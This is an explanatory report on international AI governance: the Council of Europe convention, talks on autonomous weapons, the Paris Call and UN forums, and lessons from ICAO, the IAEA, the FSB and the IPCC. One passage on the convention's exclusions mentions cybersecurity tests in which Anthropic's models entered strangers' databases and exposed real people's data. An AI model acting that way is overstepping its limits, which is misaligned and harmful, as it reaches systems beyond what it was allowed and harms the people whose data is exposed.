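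Whether she can use any of this against a private employer depends on where she lives. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" and may choose how. It can apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it has to declare which. Three declarations were on record in October 2026:

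| Signatory | Declared approach to private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures |
| EU | Apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act |

The choice gives governments that dislike regulating business a reason to join, but it also makes the convention mean different things in different countries. The EU's declaration also ties the convention to the AI Act's timetable, so a German applicant gains little from the convention before December 2027, when the Act's high-risk duties begin.

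The convention has wide exclusions. It does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect national security, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models entered strangers' databases might meet that condition, because they exposed real people's data, but a biological test done quietly in a laboratory probably wouldn't.

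The convention requires states to have measures for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For models that will be released to users, these measures must require testing before first use "where appropriate". A government could argue that testing for biological risks is appropriate because a pandemic threatens the right to life. Another government could disagree, and the convention gives nobody the power to overrule it.

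Each state must name an independent body to oversee compliance and give it enough powers, expertise and money. States also report to a Conference of the Parties, for the first time within two years of joining. The conference can discuss a report, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. It has no inspectors and can't impose penalties, and nobody can take a complaint under the convention to an international court.

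None of these arrangements is operating yet, because the convention isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May, as of late October 2026. The EU's ratification, which the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls a milestone, doesn't count toward the three because the EU isn't a member state. Three of the four ratifications still missing therefore have to come from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

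The Council of Europe's AI convention would enter into force about 31 months after it opened for signature. The Council's cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, had the same threshold and took about as long, and it now has around 80 parties, so the delay alone is no sign of failure. The AI convention's membership is a bigger concern. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden, but signing doesn't oblige it to carry out the convention's duties, and ratification would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. China hasn't signed, and neither has any African country. Countries that didn't help draft the convention, such as Kenya, can't join until it is in force and every existing party agrees to invite them.

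### Talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and resolution 79/325 all exclude military AI. EU lawmakers left the subject to public international law, so the state of that law matters.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at the UN in Geneva since 2014. The talks fall under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members include the United States, Russia and China. The group handling these talks works by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. In 2019 it adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 members told it to draft the elements of a possible instrument in time for a review conference in November 2026. There was still no treaty by autumn 2026.

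Supporters of a ban have tried to get round the consensus rule through the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty, but it can't bind states that refuse to sign one.

Some binding law already applies to military AI. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence included in its list, requires a state to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Claims about gaps in the regulation of military AI can be checked against this requirement. But each state reviews its own weapons and needn't publish the result, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Even a new treaty on autonomous weapons would probably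 not cover a model that plans cyberattacks or sorts intelligence for human officers.

### What the OECD and UNESCO have delivered

The two best-known sets of international AI principles are not legally binding. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, when they had 47 adherents, including the EU. UNESCO's member states adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, so it has nearly universal support. OECD staff compare national policies, publish their findings and run the G7's reporting framework, while UNESCO relies mainly on governments to report on themselves.

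Non-binding agreements can shape binding law. The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD does, and the EU's definition is close to it. If German, Japanese and Canadian regulators mean roughly the same thing by "AI system", the OECD is much of the reason, even though it can't compel any of them to use its definition.

UNESCO's main practical product is a readiness assessment, which identifies what a country's laws and institutions lack. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence suggested that countries use it to find their own gaps. The assessment is useful to a ministry that wants to act but doesn't know where to begin. It cannot make a ministry act on the results, and the widespread lack of implementation that Adams and colleagues found suggests that ministries often don't. UNESCO is also due to lose its most important member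 for AI, the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

Neither instrument sets a test for biological risks. The OECD's principles call for AI that is robust, secure and safe, but a developer could sincerely endorse that without running any tests.

### New forums in 2026

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, to widen access to AI and coordinate rules and standards. A year later it had 29 signatories, more than the Council of Europe's convention had attracted in two years, although governments commit to less by joining a body for cooperation than by promising to change their laws. Under China's proposal, the organisation would not inspect models or be able to order a developer to stop. It is too new to have much of a record, and its most likely early results are training and shared infrastructure,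 which many poorer countries also asked for in Geneva.

France chose a smaller group that included companies. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

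The alerts are the most valuable part of the Paris Call, because no general international channel for AI incidents exists and companies can start sending them without waiting for a law. If the next incident becomes public, it will be easy to check whether signatories sent alerts. The promise on testing is weaker because it uses the same two words as the Council of Europe's convention, and here the companies can decide what is appropriate.

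Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His proposal goes well beyond the remit of the Dialogue, which has no oversight function. States have not agreed to the deadline.

Guterres's earlier deadline is a reason to doubt that states will meet the one-year deadline he proposed in Bridgetown. In 2023 he asked them to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, which gave them far longer. He also won't be in office to press states to act, because a new Secretary-General takes over in January 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's role in AI. But governments that want a framework wouldn't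 need to create a new process for it, because the May Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact both fall at about the right time.

### Universal forums or small ones

Supporters of universal forums argue that they are fairer, since AI affects people in Nairobi and Kenya's government should therefore have a say in the rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence adds that they are more effective, because rules covering only some countries invite a race to the bottom elsewhere, and small groups defeat their own aims by leaving out countries they will later need.

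Smaller groups can move faster than the UN and choose members who know the subject. Two scientific reports allow a rough comparison because Yoshua Bengio led both. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023, and an interim version came out about six months later. UN members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024 and received its preliminary report 22 months later. The panel wrote the report quickly, so nearly all the extra time went on negotiating the mandate and choosing forty people from 2,600 applicants. The UN won't have to repeat most of that work every year, so its speed disadvantage is smaller than this comparison suggests.

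Bletchley also shows that a small meeting can include rivals. The United States and China both signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU. But China isn't in the later network of safety institutes.

The United States and China now take very different positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. It prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies and direct deals, such as the agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers. China supports a central role for the UN and voted for the panel. This position constrains China little, since the UN bodies can't give orders to Chinese developers, and it wins goodwill among countries that resent their exclusion. China has also founded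 its own organisation, so its commitment to universal forums has limits too.

The number of countries an agreement needs depends on the gap it is meant to fill. If the United States and China, whose developers build most frontier models, both required the biological test and acted on the results, the requirement would cover most of the models that people use in Kenya, even if Kenya took no part in the negotiations. For this purpose, the Paris Call is weak because those two governments are absent, and another fifty small signatories wouldn't make up for that. Incident warnings need wider membership because a model can disrupt a hospital anywhere, and a warning system with 29 members leaves the rest of the world uninformed.

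But a deal between two governments would leave Pakistan's question about gatekeeping open. A testing rule written by the US and China could work like the US export-control order of June 2026, with the two countries deciding which models everyone else may have. Poorer countries therefore have good reason to want to take part, even where doing so adds nothing to safety.

The UN Security Council could in principle require every country to make its AI developers test for biological risks, because its resolutions can bind all UN members. In 2004 its resolution 1540 required each member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. The council met on AI on 23 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman arrived to speak (Jahangir and Hendrix). However, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the United States, which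 has the most developers to regulate, has rejected international control. If it changed its position, the council's fifteen members would be making law for all 193 UN member states.

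## Lessons from aviation, nuclear energy, finance and climate

Governments have built international bodies for other risks that cross borders, and researchers use those bodies as evidence of what could work for AI. A careful comparison starts with a function that AI needs, such as checking whether national regulators do their job. Researchers then find a body that has performed this function, work out which conditions allowed it to, and ask whether AI shares them. The technologies can be as different as airliners and language models, since both need a competent regulator.

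Such comparisons provide modest evidence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of these works warn that the nuclear age is a single case, and that nobody can rerun history without an institution to see what difference it made. Hatz still finds the comparisons useful, partly because they can show that a particular nuclear policy would fail for AI.

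### ICAO: audits of governments

In late 1944, with airlines about to expand after the war, more than fifty states met in Chicago and drew up a treaty on civil aviation. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, which sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences and the condition of aircraft. Governments, rather than ICAO, license and inspect airlines, and ICAO has audited those governments since 1999.

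ICAO auditors ask a government a standard list of questions about its laws, inspectors and accident investigations. The government's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. If a government lets an airline operate without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate danger, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and share the details with all its members. By January 2025, the audits had covered 187 states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic.

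ICAO can't ground airlines, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from its members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short of ICAO standards, and that China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to fix the problems auditors find. Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Many other governments are slower. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives a world average of 69 percent for 2025 and lists resolving known safety problems among the greatest weaknesses.

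The system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had certified the design after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and other countries had largely relied on its certificate. ICAO audits a regulator's general ability, so its audits are poorly suited to detecting whether the regulator has trusted one manufacturer too much. A similar system for AI would have the same weakness in the United States and China, where it matters most, because each country would be regulating its own most valuable developers.

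### The IAEA: inspections

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, when three countries had already tested nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The agency helps its members use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and in return they let its inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required these inspections in every treaty member without nuclear weapons.

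The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can order sanctions, and its permanent members often disagree. The agency also started small, with first inspection rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

Iraq accepted these regular inspections during the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors were visiting. The inspectors missed the programme because the IAEA mainly checked the material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed the programme, the IAEA adopted a stronger protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, but only in states that accept it. An AI agency that tested only the models developers told it about could likewise miss a dangerous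 model in internal use.

### The Financial Stability Board: coordination without a treaty

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could act this fast because they enlarged an existing forum, which didn't require a treaty. The board's charter creates no legal obligations. Its members, which are mostly finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, promise to adopt agreed standards and to let other members review their progress. The board publishes the reviews, so a country that lags risks embarrassment and the distrust of investors.

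Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and the board's standards called for a plan to wind up such a bank in an orderly way. Swiss authorities had a plan when the bank ran into trouble in March 2023, but instead used emergency legislation and public guarantees to arrange its sale to its rival UBS. The FSB had persuaded Switzerland to prepare for a crisis, but it had no power to make the authorities follow the plan.

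A board for AI similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) could start quickly, perhaps from the network of AI safety institutes. But the FSB's members could already inspect banks and write binding rules for them, whereas most safety institutes can't act on their own test results.

### The IPCC: scientific assessment

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, when governments wanted an agreed account of climate science. The IPCC recruits scientists to assess published studies. It does no research of its own and can't tell governments what to do. For a recent assessment, 234 authors from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

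Governments then approve the summary line by line, and any change they make must agree with the scientists' full report. This is slow, but a government can't easily dispute a sentence it has approved, and most of the IPCC's influence comes from that.

The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that reviewers let through although no sound research supported it. The error damaged the panel's reputation, and after an outside review in 2010 it adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The UN's AI panel has a harder subject, as Ho and colleagues warn that research on AI risks is thin compared with climate science, leaving an AI panel with less settled evidence to protect it from political pressure.

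### A proposal to certify national regulators

Trager and colleagues base their design mainly on ICAO and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It would work in four steps:

1. A group of states sets up an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum standards. These could require licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for big data centres.
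2. The organisation certifies countries that have put the standards into law and can enforce them. It doesn't certify companies.
3. Certified countries refuse products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
4. A country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law to become certified.

The last step is the cleverest because it makes punishment automatic unless a government changes its law. Punishing a rule-breaker is expensive and damages goodwill, so each state normally hopes that another will do it. In the earlier two-state example, a lax state gains 1 unit by staying lax when the other is strict, so the threat of losing access to the other's market would deter it if it lost more than 1 unit as a result.

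The design would also help countries with few experts. If Kenya asked, the organisation would monitor Kenyan companies for the government, and Kenya would impose any penalties. If the standards included the biological-weapons test, Kenya could bar models from countries that didn't require the test.

The scheme's weakness is that trade restrictions only work on countries that need access to other countries' markets. If the United States and China, which build most frontier models, both stayed out, the certified countries would have to give up the best AI systems, and they would probably abandon the scheme instead. Aviation didn't have this problem because the United States was one of the enforcers. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests starting with "just a few major players", but these would have to include the United States or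 China. The full proposal called for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years after the Bletchley summit, no such organisation exists.

Belfield revises the plan by returning to the IAEA as a model. His international agency would monitor companies and data centres, at first remotely and later perhaps through inspections. A second agreement would restrict advanced chips to countries that complied. This approach would deal better with a regulator that is too close to its industry, as in the Boeing case.

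Trager and colleagues wanted to keep international inspectors out of the leading laboratories because the inspectors might carry technical secrets to rival states. They point out that some states are believed to have used the IAEA in this way. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that the worry is justified. A government is unlikely to give foreign inspectors what a company won't show the public, unless the government gets something valuable in return.

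Belfield's plan is also partly out of date. He wrote it in September 2024 and relied on a US executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### A choice of institutions by function

Ho and colleagues list eight functions, such as building scientific consensus, setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs like chips. They group these into four possible institutions.

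| Possible institution | What it would do | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on | IPCC | Thin research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
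| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

This approach lets governments start with whichever institution they can agree on. The UN's scientific panel, which is close to the first institution, already exists even though governments haven't agreed on the second. The institutions could also support each other. For instance, a country might accept monitoring in exchange for access to models through the collaborative.

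Ho and colleagues are cautious about all four and don't claim that their grouping is the best one. Both proposals use ICAO as a model, but they aren't independent support for it because Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both. The second paper had three co-authors who worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that such institutions would oversee.

### How well AI fits the precedents

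Governments ran the early nuclear programmes themselves, so a government that signed an agreement could carry it out. Private companies build frontier AI models, so a state would need legal power over its developers before it could carry out an agreement, and few states have that power. Aviation is closer to AI in this respect, since many airlines and nearly all large manufacturers are companies, but their governments were already licensing them when ICAO's audits began.

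A more serious difference is that the files that make up a trained model are easy to copy. An inspector can weigh uranium and seal a container, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Hatz cites research that found no direct nuclear parallel for this danger. Chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, but they do little to stop someone from running a stolen or published one.

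AI's need for computing power supports the comparison with nuclear energy. Belfield answers the objection that AI is "intangible" by pointing out that training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres. He also reports that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while sensitive nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that states apply nuclear export controls and the IAEA has no such power. An AI agency would likewise depend on the few governments that can block the sale of chips.

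The advantage may also shrink as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more organisations could afford it than any inspectorate could visit. Institutions have moved much more slowly. ICAO introduced universal audits about 55 years after the Chicago conference, and the IAEA took 40 years to get its stronger protocol.

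AI's civilian benefits give an agency something to offer countries. The World Internet Conference recommends one part of the IAEA's record for AI, its combination of help and inspection. But nuclear technology reaches most people only as electricity, whereas businesses and public services use AI directly, so cutting a country off from AI would hurt many innocent people.

The interests of the great powers may matter more than any of these features. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI, though they think the powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous models away from small groups. If they are right, an agreement to test whether models can help make biological weapons is more likely to succeed than one that slows the leading developers, because neither the United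 States nor China benefits from AI helping terrorists develop a pathogen.

### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. A central body has more power than several separate ones. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Taking part in a single body also costs less, which matters most to poor countries and charities that can't send people to every meeting.

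Separate bodies can undo each other's work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. Something similar could happen in AI if a development agency spread a model that a safety body hadn't tested.

But large negotiations are slow. Nineteen countries needed 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 countries needed 91 months for the round that began in 1986. Wide membership also tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly, governments may be unwilling to try again.

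Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. They advised watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. Later writers have mostly favoured several linked bodies. Hatz found many who thought it wrong to copy any single institution, and Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues similarly argued for a network. Belfield expects a central agency to grow out of such a network, much as scattered trade agreements eventually led to the World Trade Organization.

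Six years on, the existing bodies fill gaps poorly, since dozens of them work on AI but none coordinates the response to a cross-border emergency. That is a good argument for centralising emergency warnings, because a government that has to watch ten channels will eventually miss a message. It is a weaker argument for centralising tests, because two institutes that examine the same model can catch each other's mistakes.

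### The institutions that failed

ICAO, the IAEA, the FSB and the IPCC have all had failures, but all four still exist, and studying only organizations that survived can be misleading. Suppose governments tried 30 times to create a body with inspectors and succeeded 6 times (20 percent), and tried 5 times to create one without inspectors and succeeded twice (40 percent). Attempts without inspectors would have succeeded twice as often, but six of the eight surviving bodies would have inspectors, so someone who studied only those eight could wrongly conclude that inspectors were the key to success.

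In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve America's lead, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China could see an AI agency designed by the United States the same way.

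Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. This case is at least as relevant to AI as the IAEA is, because biological research, like AI, is widespread, useful to civilians and full of commercial secrets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties "the strongest precedents" for enforceable AI rules. They are the strongest partly because governments agreed on inspections in those two fields.

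A better method is to count the failures as well. Trager and colleagues cite a review that pooled 82 of the better studies on the effects of treaties and found that most treaties had failed to achieve their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the others. Trager and colleagues take this as support for linking AI safety to trade. The review does support having some kind of penalty, but the successful treaties were themselves about trade and finance, so it doesn't show that adding trade restrictions would make a safety treaty work.
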